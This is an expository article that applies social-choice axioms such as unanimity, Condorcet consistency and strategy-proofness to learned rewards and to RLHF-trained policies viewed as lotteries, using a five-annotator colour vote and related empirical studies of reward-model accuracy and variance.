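# Testing social-choice axioms on learned rewards and on the trained policy

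## From annotators' comparisons to a reward and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they marked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how today's wider set of post-training techniques, which developers apply once a model has learned to predict text, developed around this method.

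People disagree about which response is better, but the developer trains a single model on their feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who depend on it. This trade-off results from the training method, and nobody at the company chose it.

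Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, deals with trade-offs of this kind, mostly in voting rules. Here, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the candidates. A *profile* is all annotators' preferences over a fixed set of responses to one prompt. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. If that is right, we can check which axioms a training method satisfies, as theorists do for voting rules.

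In this field, an *axiom* is a property that a method of combining preferences should have. People disagree about which axioms matter. Borda, Condorcet and their successors studied how particular voting procedures behaved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead began with the properties one might require and asked which procedures have them. One such property is Pareto optimality, which requires the method to rank a above b if every voter prefers a to b. Another is Condorcet consistency. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in turn, and a Condorcet-consistent rule selects that candidate whenever there is one.

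### Five annotators and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five annotators rank three possible answers, Red, Green and Blue, to a question about the model's favourite colour. Two annotators rank Red first, Green second and Blue last. The other three rank Blue first, Red second and Green last.

Annotators usually see two responses at a time, so it helps to break these rankings into pairs:

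- Red against Green: 5 to 0
- Blue against Red: 3 to 2
- Blue against Green: 3 to 2

Everyone prefers Red to Green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, and in fact three of the five annotators like it best of all.

Another way to rank the responses is by *Borda score*, the total number of pairwise votes a response wins against all other candidates. Red wins 5 votes against Green and 2 against Blue, for a score of 7. Blue wins 3 against each of the others, for 6. Green wins 2 against Blue and none against Red, for 2. Red comes first by one vote.

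Borda and Condorcet themselves disagreed about which candidate should win in a case like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents a similar vote in which there are good arguments for both men's choices. The case for Red is that nobody ranks it last. Blue has majority support, but two people rank it last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is why Red wins under it here.

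The three-colour example is a toy, but researchers have similar profiles from real annotators. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) use 1,399 profiles from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, each with four candidate responses and an average of about 17 annotators. Both settings leave out generalization. In a real model, learning that people prefer one response to another also shifts the probabilities of responses nobody compared, because the model treats similar texts similarly. Holliday and colleagues exclude this effect on purpose, so that any failure they find can be attributed to how the method combines preferences.

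### Fitting the reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The developer starts with a model already fine-tuned on good example answers, samples pairs of responses from it, and asks annotators to choose between the responses in each pair. The developer then fits a *reward*, a function r that gives each response a number. In practice, r is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score.

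To connect scores with choices, the developer assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, on which an annotator prefers a to b with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

A response with reward r has *strength* exp(r). Under the model, the probability that a beats b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

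The model treats all annotators as one noisy judge. When they really disagree, no choice of r may reproduce their votes, and the best fit is a compromise. It turns out to be a familiar one: **if the reward can take any value on each response, and every annotator judges every pair, the fitted reward ranks the responses by Borda score.**

The proof is short. Write c(x,y) for the number of annotators who prefer x to y, n for the number of annotators, B(x) for the Borda score of x, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The fitted reward maximizes the log-likelihood of the votes,

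Σ c(x,y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

summed over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each r(x) is zero. Working this out gives

B(x) = n Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over every y other than x.

The left side is the number of votes x won, and the right side is its expected number under the model, so the fit matches every response's total. Since σ(0) = 1/2, adding n/2 to both sides amounts to letting x also compete against itself, which makes the sum on the right run over all the responses. That sum is the same strictly increasing function of r(x) for every x, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

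Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the ranking result into the study of RLHF.

For the colour vote, set Blue's strength to 1 and solve. The strengths come out at about 1.357 for Red, 1 for Blue and 0.289 for Green. Red's total is easy to check:

5 × 1.357/(1.357 + 1) + 5 × 1.357/(1.357 + 0.289) ≈ 2.88 + 4.12 = 7.

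The fitted model matches the totals but not the individual contests. It predicts that Red beats Blue 58% of the time, though only 40% of the annotators prefer Red, and that Red beats Green 82% of the time, though all of them prefer Red. To match both figures, it would have to place Blue far above Green, but the annotators split 3 to 2 on that pair. The fit therefore spreads the error across the contests, and in doing so reverses the majority's preference between Red and Blue.

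The theorem has conditions, and some of them matter a good deal in practice.

One concerns which pairs the annotators see. If the developer samples some responses more often than others, the reward follows a weighted Borda score, the probability that a response beats a randomly sampled rival. In the colour vote, suppose Red and Blue appear equally often and Green appears with probability g. Red then keeps first place only while g is above one fifth. Below that, Red's large margin over Green carries too little weight to keep it ahead of Blue, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% swaps the top two. This dependence on sampling remains even with infinitely many comparisons.

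The reward also depends on how the developer handles split votes. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to one majority label before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour vote, this gives the ranking Blue, Red, Green.

A real reward model also cannot set each score independently, because it computes scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that if the reward must be linear in given features, Bradley–Terry fitting can fail even Pareto optimality.

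Finally, a finite best fit has to exist. If one response won all its votes, the likelihood would keep rising as its reward grew, so no finite reward would maximise it. A 1957 theorem of Ford's, restated by Holliday and colleagues, gives a sufficient condition. It uses a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever at least one annotator prefers x to y. If every response can be reached from every other along the arrows, the strengths are finite and unique up to a common factor. The colours meet this condition because the arrows run from Red to Green to Blue and back to Red. Of the 1,399 CoVal profiles, 1,320 also meet it.

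### Training the policy

The trained model draws its answer to a prompt from the *policy*, not the reward. The policy, written π, is a probability distribution over responses. In social choice terms, π is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over candidates treated as the outcome of a vote.

Training starts from the *reference model* ρ, the model as it was before preference training. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

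J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of π from ρ, which measures how far the policy has moved from ρ and is zero when the two are equal. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps π closer to ρ. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.) Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward is only accurate on text like the text it was fitted to, and because without the penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

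This problem has an exact solution. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself:

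**π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).**

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The ratio π(y)/ρ(y) is the *lift* of the response y. A response with zero probability under ρ stays at zero, whatever its reward.

The formula assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that the optimizer finds the best one. Actual training only approximates this.

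Suppose the reference model is uniform, so that each colour has probability one third. The table gives the policy for three values of β, with the model sampling at temperature 1, which leaves its output distribution unchanged.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Strength, exp(r) | 1.357 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Reward, r | 0.305 | 0 | −1.241 |
| Policy at β = 10 | 35.4% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
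| Policy at β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | almost 0 |

Changing β never changes the order, but it changes the percentages greatly. The odds of Red against Blue are exp(0.305/β), which is 1.36 at β = 1 and about 21 at β = 0.1. At the lower value, Red's lead of one Borda vote makes the policy nearly certain to choose Red over Blue. Holliday and colleagues note that 0.1 is the default value of β in Rafailov and colleagues' work.

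Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a version of this on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 2,048 comparisons from a population with the same preferences as in the colour vote, fitted a reward, and trained the policy with the KL coefficient β set to zero. The policy answered Red with probability close to one. This agrees with the formula, which puts all the probability on the highest-reward response as β approaches zero.

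### Two methods without a separate reward

Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without fitting a separate reward. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of π and ρ, then substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z cancels. With unrestricted policies and the same comparisons, the optimum is the one derived above.

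*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) departs further from the pipeline because it doesn't need to score responses individually. It trains a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one to the other. It then trains toward the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimized to produce the response people prefer, with a KL penalty whose coefficient is τ.

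With NLHF, only the policy can be tested against an axiom. With RLHF, either the reward or the policy can be, and researchers have tested both. Ge and colleagues rank the candidates by reward and test that ranking. Holliday and colleagues test the policy's lottery, treating it as the output of a *reference-dependent probabilistic voting rule*, which takes a profile and a reference distribution and returns a lottery. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward with good aggregation properties need not lead to a policy that has them too. For the colour vote, this leaves open whether the ranking Red, Blue, Green or the percentages should satisfy the axioms.

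## Axioms checked on the reward's ranking

The simplest way to test a reward is to look only at how it ranks responses and ignore its exact values, as Ge and colleagues do. Reward learning then takes in many rankings and returns one, like the procedures Arrow studied. The standard axioms apply to it with little change, and Ge and colleagues concentrate on two of them.

*Unanimity* is another name for Pareto optimality, which concerns pairs on which every annotator agrees. *Pairwise majority consistency* extends Condorcet consistency from the winner to the whole ranking. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates, the method must return that ranking, provided some available reward can produce it. If the majorities form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, no ranking agrees with all of them, so the axiom requires nothing.

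In the colour vote, all five annotators agree on only one pair, ranking Red above Green. The fitted reward also ranks Red above Green, so it passes unanimity. It fails majority consistency because it ranks the colours Red, Blue, Green, while the majority ranking is Blue, Red, Green.

The fitted reward passes because it follows the Borda ranking. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, and each annotator's preferences form a ranking. Anyone who prefers b to some third response c must also prefer a to c, so a wins at least as many votes against c as b does. In the direct contest, a wins all n votes and b wins none. The Borda score of a is therefore at least n higher than b's, so the fitted reward puts a above b.

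The failure disappears if the developer reduces each pair to its majority label, because the resulting Copeland ranking satisfies both axioms. When a ranking agrees with every majority, its top candidate wins every contest, the next loses only one, and so on, so ordering candidates by contests won reproduces that ranking.

All this assumes an unrestricted reward. Ge and colleagues found that unanimity can fail when the reward is linear, and making the reward more flexible need not prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and, under suitable bounds on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width.

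Unanimity constrains the reward on few pairs of responses, because large groups rarely agree completely. Halpern and colleagues defend it as a minimum standard, since a reward that violates it overrides the strongest possible consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all three, giving the better one a lower reward is hard to justify.

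### Scores for responses nobody has compared

Annotators see only a tiny sample of the responses a model could write, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. Developers rely on the reward to score the remaining responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that this difference changes which axioms make sense. In their view, an axiom for reward models must apply to scores, because reward learning produces a score for every response instead of a single winner. The axiom must also distinguish the responses and voters in the training data from all others.

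Their version of unanimity gives each voter a personal reward, linear in features of the text, and sets a margin ε. If every voter in the population values response a above response a′ by more than ε, the learned score of a must also exceed that of a′ by more than ε. This applies even if some voters were never asked and the two responses were never compared. With ε = 0, this is ordinary unanimity applied to every possible response.

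A reward can satisfy unanimity on the candidates that annotators judged but violate it elsewhere in the feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity across the whole space if the feature differences between compared candidates all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparison data are far from this uniform, so the result is mainly a reason to think about which pairs to collect.

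Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing. It requires a to score higher than a′ when the *average* voter's reward for a is higher by more than ε. They present this average as capturing majority preference, but the two can disagree. Suppose the three annotators who prefer Blue to Red value it one point higher, while the two who prefer Red value it three points higher. The average then favours Red by 0.6 points. With ε = 0, their definition would require Red to score above Blue, whereas majority consistency requires Blue to score above Red.

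Dai and Fleisig also argue that some voting axioms lose their meaning for reward models. The majority criterion says that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters should win, and resolvability says that the rule should produce no ties. Both are about choosing a single winner, and they find "no clear translation" for either. Strategyproofness is a rule's resistance to voters who misreport their preferences. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a set of scores.

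Whether the majority criterion applies depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so it picks a winner, and the criterion applies as it would in any election. Among the three colours, the winner is Red. This violates the criterion, because three of the five annotators rank Blue first.

Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and its response together as one alternative, so their axioms also cover comparisons between answers to different prompts. These comparisons do not affect the ideal policy. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt multiplies every factor exp(r/β) for that prompt by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

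### Why test the reward at all?

The best reason to test the reward, which users never deal with directly, is that it helps to locate a fault. Suppose the annotators' consensus favours Red, but the trained model answers Green more often. The reward may have ranked Green higher, the reference model may have favoured Green too strongly for training to overcome, or the optimizer may have failed to find the best policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) points out that evaluating the policy alone cannot separate errors in learning the reward from errors in optimizing against it. If the reward ranks Red above Green, the aggregation step respected the consensus, and the developer should look for the fault in the reference model or the optimizer.

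Testing the reward also takes much less compute, since it only requires scoring some candidates, whereas testing the policy requires training a language model first. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained one policy for each reward model they studied and stopped at nine because of the cost. Axioms that compare two profiles, for instance before and after one annotator joins, take even more compute because each check needs two trained policies.

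Finally, researchers publish reward models that others download to train their own language models. A reward model's ranking is the same whichever reference model and β they choose, so one test of the ranking is useful to all of them.

### The same ranking can give very different policies

The main objection is that the policy depends on the margins between scores, which a ranking omits. The table compares the policies for two rewards under a uniform reference model at β = 1. The first is the reward fitted to the colour vote, and the second raises Red's score from 0.305 to 3 and leaves Blue's and Green's unchanged.

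| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 0.305 | 0 | −1.241 |
| Resulting policy | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Reward with Red raised | 3 | 0 | −1.241 |
| Resulting policy | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Both rewards rank the colours Red, Blue, Green, so they both pass unanimity and fail majority consistency. But one produces a model that gives Red about half the time, and the other produces one that almost always gives Red. The raised reward also fits the votes very badly, which no axiom about rankings can detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it predicts that Red beats Blue 95% of the time, but only 40% of the annotators prefer Red to Blue.

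No value of β makes the fitted reward produce the same policy as the raised reward, because the two rewards differ in their relative gaps and β adjusts only the overall scale. Dividing β by ten, for example, has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. If the developer kept the fitted reward and lowered β to about 0.102 to match the raised reward's odds of Red against Blue, Green would appear about once in four million answers, compared with once in 74 under the raised reward.

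The ranking barely constrains the policy. If a policy π gives Red more probability than Blue, Blue more than Green, and Green more than zero, then under a uniform reference model the reward r(y) = β log π(y) produces exactly that policy and ranks the colours in the same order. With other reference models, the ranking determines only the order of the lifts, π(y)/π_ref(y), and not which response is most likely.

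The majority-label version of the colour vote shows how much the two tests can differ. Once the developer discards the minority votes, Blue wins every vote that remains, so the fit has no finite optimum and the gaps between the rewards keep growing. Ge and colleagues can still define a ranking by taking one produced by rewards that fit arbitrarily close to the best. This ranking is Blue, Red, Green, and it passes both axioms. The policy, however, depends on when the developer stops fitting the reward. If the developer stops early, the policy gives the three colours almost equally often, but after enough fitting it answers Blue almost every time.

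An axiom can also hold for the ranking and fail for the policy. *Positive involvement* says that adding an annotator who ranks a response first should not hurt that response. The Borda ranking satisfies this because, with m responses, the new annotator adds m − 1 votes to their favourite and at most m − 2 to any other, so no response can overtake the favourite. But the extra ballot changes all the fitted rewards, and the favourite's reward can fall relative to another response's even though its Borda score rises relative to that response's. Holliday and colleagues prove that, for every β, there are cases in which the favourite's probability falls. They also show that using Borda scores as rewards avoids the problem, although for complete rankings these scores put the responses in the same order as the fitted rewards.

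### Does an accurate reward produce a good policy?

Researchers have run this comparison for *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that a reward puts in the right order, but not for axioms. Like the axioms above, accuracy depends only on the ranking. But the experiments usually measure it against one correct order for each pair, taken from a human vote or from another reward model that stands in for the truth. They can therefore show how much a ranking reveals about the policy, but not whether a method treats disagreeing annotators well.

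Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They also measured how much of the possible improvement in the true reward they lost by optimizing against the proxy instead.

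Accuracy predicted the outcome, but loosely. The Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings, was 0.753 when the policy used best-of-n sampling and 0.610 when the researchers trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. Proxies of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation under PPO to best-of-n being more stable. One would also expect this difference if margins matter, since best-of-n uses only the ranking.

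*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, across 113 reward models. Scores on the benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n performance. For RLHF training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

Frick and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result for accuracy. Each of their nine reward models scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the researchers paired the top-scoring response with one from a randomly chosen rank, and used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the top-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of how well its policy did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Its RewardBench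 score was negatively correlated with the policy's success, so the choice of pairs used to measure accuracy matters a great deal.

However, margins could not affect the results in this design, because each reward model was used only to select responses by rank for the training pairs. The two colour rewards in the table would have produced identical training data. Frick and colleagues caution that they used one base model and an offline method, and that algorithms such as PPO may require different properties in a reward.

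Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the margins directly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They took a strong reward model as the truth and made a copy that ranked every response identically, and so was 100% accurate, but had smaller margins between responses. They put all the rewards on a common scale and compared the copy with five ordinary reward models, which correctly ordered between 59% and 66% of the policy's own response pairs. When they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each reward model, the true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate models.

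Their explanation is *reward variance*, which is how much the reward varies across responses drawn from the policy. Under a uniform policy, it is about 0.45 for the fitted colour reward and 3.17 for the one with Red raised. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat, so gradient-based training makes little progress. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller multiplies this minimum time by ten.

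After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the flattened copy, and with so few reward models, neither number is precise. Accuracy was still useful, since an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in long training runs, where an inaccurate reward can eventually make the policy worse.

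In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models and found that the best reward model varied with the language model. This weakens the argument that a reward model can be tested once for many policies. Its ranking of responses stays the same across policies, but the variance of its rewards depends on which responses a given policy is likely to produce.

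Accuracy also leaves out whether a reward model chose the right response for a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy was within one percentage point of each other on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, the measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of coding, science and instruction following while the other collapsed. The reward model used in the run that collapsed more often chose correctly for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it contained a bulleted list. According to an automated judge, this was true of 59% of its correct choices on one benchmark, against 40% for the other model. A single pair of reward models cannot establish the cause, but the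 result supports Dai and Fleisig's insistence on unseen responses. A policy in training soon writes responses unlike those in the benchmark, and a reward model that prefers bulleted lists can then rank them wrongly.

Some ranking errors, however, are harmless or even helpful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified model of training that a wrong reward for a response has little effect if the initial policy almost never produces that response. They also show that training can stall on a mediocre response that the policy already produces often, so a reward that underrates this response may speed up progress towards a better one. They therefore built versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes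 still weak. Unanimity and majority consistency don't weight errors, so a reversed pair violates them however often the policy produces the two responses.

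## Axioms checked on the policy as a lottery

The second test applies axioms to the policy's probabilities instead of the reward's ranking. It uses tools from *probabilistic social choice*, the study of rules that take a profile and return a lottery. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) surveys this field and includes the colour vote as a worked example, with letters in place of colours.

If one voter prefers a and another prefers b, any rule that picks a winner without chance must favour one of the voters or one of the candidates. Voting theorists therefore allow lotteries, which can give each candidate a probability of one half.

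### Three lotteries for the colour vote

*Random dictatorship* picks one annotator at random and returns that annotator's favourite. Three of the five annotators rank Blue first and two rank Red first, so the rule returns Blue with probability 3/5 and Red with probability 2/5.

*Proportional Borda* gives each candidate a probability proportional to its Borda score, which is 7/15 for Red, 6/15 for Blue and 2/15 for Green. An easy way to run it is to draw two colours and one annotator at random, then return the colour that annotator prefers. The colour vote has 15 equally likely combinations of pair and annotator, and Red wins seven of them.

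A *maximal lottery* needs a little more notation. Write m(x,y) for the majority margin of x over y, meaning the number of annotators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If we draw x from a lottery p and y from a lottery q, the expected margin is

Σ p(x) q(y) m(x,y).

The lottery p is maximal if this sum is at least zero for every q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and there is exactly one when the number of annotators is odd and nobody reports a tie. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Blue has a margin of 1 over each other colour, so the maximal lottery always returns Blue.

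| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Proportional Borda | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| RLHF policy, β = 1, uniform reference | 51% | 38% | 11% |

The trained policy happens to be close to proportional Borda at this value of β. At β = 0.1 it gives Red 95.5% of the time and resembles none of the three.

### What each axiom requires

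*Ex post efficiency* is the lottery version of unanimity. If every annotator prefers x to y, then y must have probability zero. Proportional Borda fails in the colour vote because it gives Green a positive probability. The RLHF policy also fails, although its reward passed unanimity.

*Condorcet consistency* requires a Condorcet winner to get probability 1. Only the maximal lottery gives Blue that much.

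*Probabilistic monotonicity* requires that the probability of x not fall when some annotators move x up in their rankings and change nothing else. If one of the Red-first annotators moves Blue above Green, Blue's probability rises from 6/15 to 7/15 under proportional Borda and stays the same under the other two rules, so all three pass.

Maximal lotteries can still break monotonicity when majorities form a cycle. Suppose there are five annotators. One ranks Red, Blue, Green; one ranks Blue, Green, Red; one ranks Blue, Red, Green; and two rank Green, Red, Blue. Red beats Blue, Blue beats Green and Green beats Red, each by 3 votes to 2, so the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. If the annotator who ranked Blue, Red, Green moves Red to the top, Red's win over Blue grows to 4 to 1, but Red's probability drops to one fifth and Green's rises to three fifths. This happens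 because each colour's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a bigger margin for Red over Blue helps Green.

A weaker property still holds, as Brandt (2022) notes in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*: strengthening x against y never lowers the probability of x *relative to* that of y. In the example, the probabilities of Red and Blue fall together.

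For lotteries, *positive involvement* means that adding an annotator who ranks x first must not lower the probability of x. *Negative involvement* means that adding one who ranks x last must not raise it. We can test both by adding a sixth annotator who ranks Blue first, Red second and Green last. Blue rises from 3/5 to 2/3 under random dictatorship and from 6/15 to 8/18 under proportional Borda, where Green also falls from 2/15 to 2/18. The maximal lottery stays on Blue.

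Cycles can also cause a colour's probability to fall when an annotator who ranks it first is added. Suppose two annotators rank Red, Blue, Green, two rank Blue, Green, Red, and two rank Green, Red, Blue, so that each colour has probability one third. Adding a seventh annotator who ranks Red, Green, Blue lowers Red's probability to one fifth, and Green's is again three fifths.

This annotator may not have lost anything, because Blue, their last choice, also falls to one fifth. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list *participation*, the property that nobody does better by not voting, among the virtues of maximal lotteries. Participation compares a draw from the new lottery with a draw from the old one, and the seventh annotator prefers each with probability one third. Participation therefore holds on the same vote where positive involvement fails. Which axiom matters more depends on whether an annotator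 cares mainly about their favourite or about the whole lottery.

*Population consistency* requires that if two separate groups produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too. Suppose a sixth annotator ranks Blue, Green, Red. The maximal lottery is Blue for this annotator alone, for the original five, and for all six together. Random dictatorship and proportional Borda always satisfy this axiom because the combined lottery is the average of the two groups' lotteries, weighted by group size.

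*Cloning consistency* requires that adding a clone of x not change the probability of any candidate other than x and its clones. Candidates are *clones* if no annotator ranks any other candidate between them. Red and Green are clones in the colour vote, even though everyone prefers Red to Green. Proportional Borda fails this axiom because adding Green lowers Blue's probability from 3/5 to 2/5.

This also explains why Borda and Condorcet pick different winners in the example. With only Red and Blue on the list, Blue has the higher Borda score, 3 to 2. Red scores higher than Blue only when Green, a worse version of Red, is added.

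*Composition consistency* also requires the rule to divide the clones' joint probability as it would if they were the only options. Random dictatorship meets this condition on the original vote, where Red gets the pair's whole 2/5 because everyone prefers it to Green. But suppose the three Blue-first annotators preferred Green to Red. Random dictatorship would then give Green 3/5 in a vote between those two colours, so Green should get 3/5 of the pair's joint probability, but it gets none because nobody ranks it first in the full vote.

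*Strategy-proofness* says that no annotator can gain by misreporting their ranking. To check this, we need to know which lotteries an annotator prefers, but annotators have only ranked single responses. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, requires that honesty give the highest expected utility under every assignment of utilities that fits the annotator's true ranking.

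Suppose a Blue-first annotator in the colour vote falsely ranks Green above Red. Under proportional Borda, this moves 1/15 of the probability from Red to Green, which is worse for the annotator. It changes nothing under the other two rules. The same lie would help the annotator under a rule that always returns the candidate with the highest Borda score, because Red's score would drop to 6, tying with Blue's, and a coin toss would pick Blue half the time. RLHF with a uniform reference approaches that rule as β approaches zero.

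Nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner, but someone sometimes can when there is a cycle. In the five-annotator cycle above, an annotator who honestly reports the ranking Red, Blue, Green gets Green, their last choice, with probability three fifths. If they pretend to rank Blue first, they get each colour with probability one third, which is better for them whatever their exact utilities.

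The table gives the general results for annotators who rank all candidates without ties.

| | Random dictatorship | Proportional Borda | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post efficiency | yes | no | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | no | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Positive and negative involvement | yes | yes | no |
| Population consistency | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning consistency | yes | no | yes |
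| Composition consistency | no | no | yes |
| Strategy-proofness | yes | yes | no |

### Two theorems on what a lottery can satisfy

No other rule could fill a whole column with "yes", because only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves this under some background conditions. Roughly, the rule must respond continuously to the profile, respect the preference of a lone voter choosing between two candidates, and return a single lottery for almost every profile. No deterministic rule satisfies both axioms.

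Their proof starts with two candidates, where the axioms force majority rule. It then supposes that some rule satisfies the axioms but returns a lottery that isn't maximal. From this they construct a region of profiles, all with the same Condorcet winner, for which the rule must return both a lottery that puts all the probability on the winner and one that splits it evenly among several candidates. That contradicts the condition that ties are rare.

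Brandl and colleagues also give a version that replaces composition consistency with cloning consistency and Condorcet consistency. Other theorists had identified population consistency as the defining property of Borda's rule, so Brandl and colleagues see the result as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to finite numbers of voters and weakens the continuity condition. The paper also shows that several background conditions are necessary. For example, a rule that accepts every lottery as an outcome for every profile satisfies both axioms, and only the requirement that an extra voter can break a tie excludes it. The theorem also assumes an infinite supply of possible candidates, which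 suits text better than elections, though any single vote involves finitely many.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think developers should train models to behave like maximal lotteries. They also cite a result that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets the main requirements of Arrow's theorem, adapted to lotteries. Holliday and colleagues are more cautious because they don't find the axioms in the 2015 theorem clearly more compelling than monotonicity.

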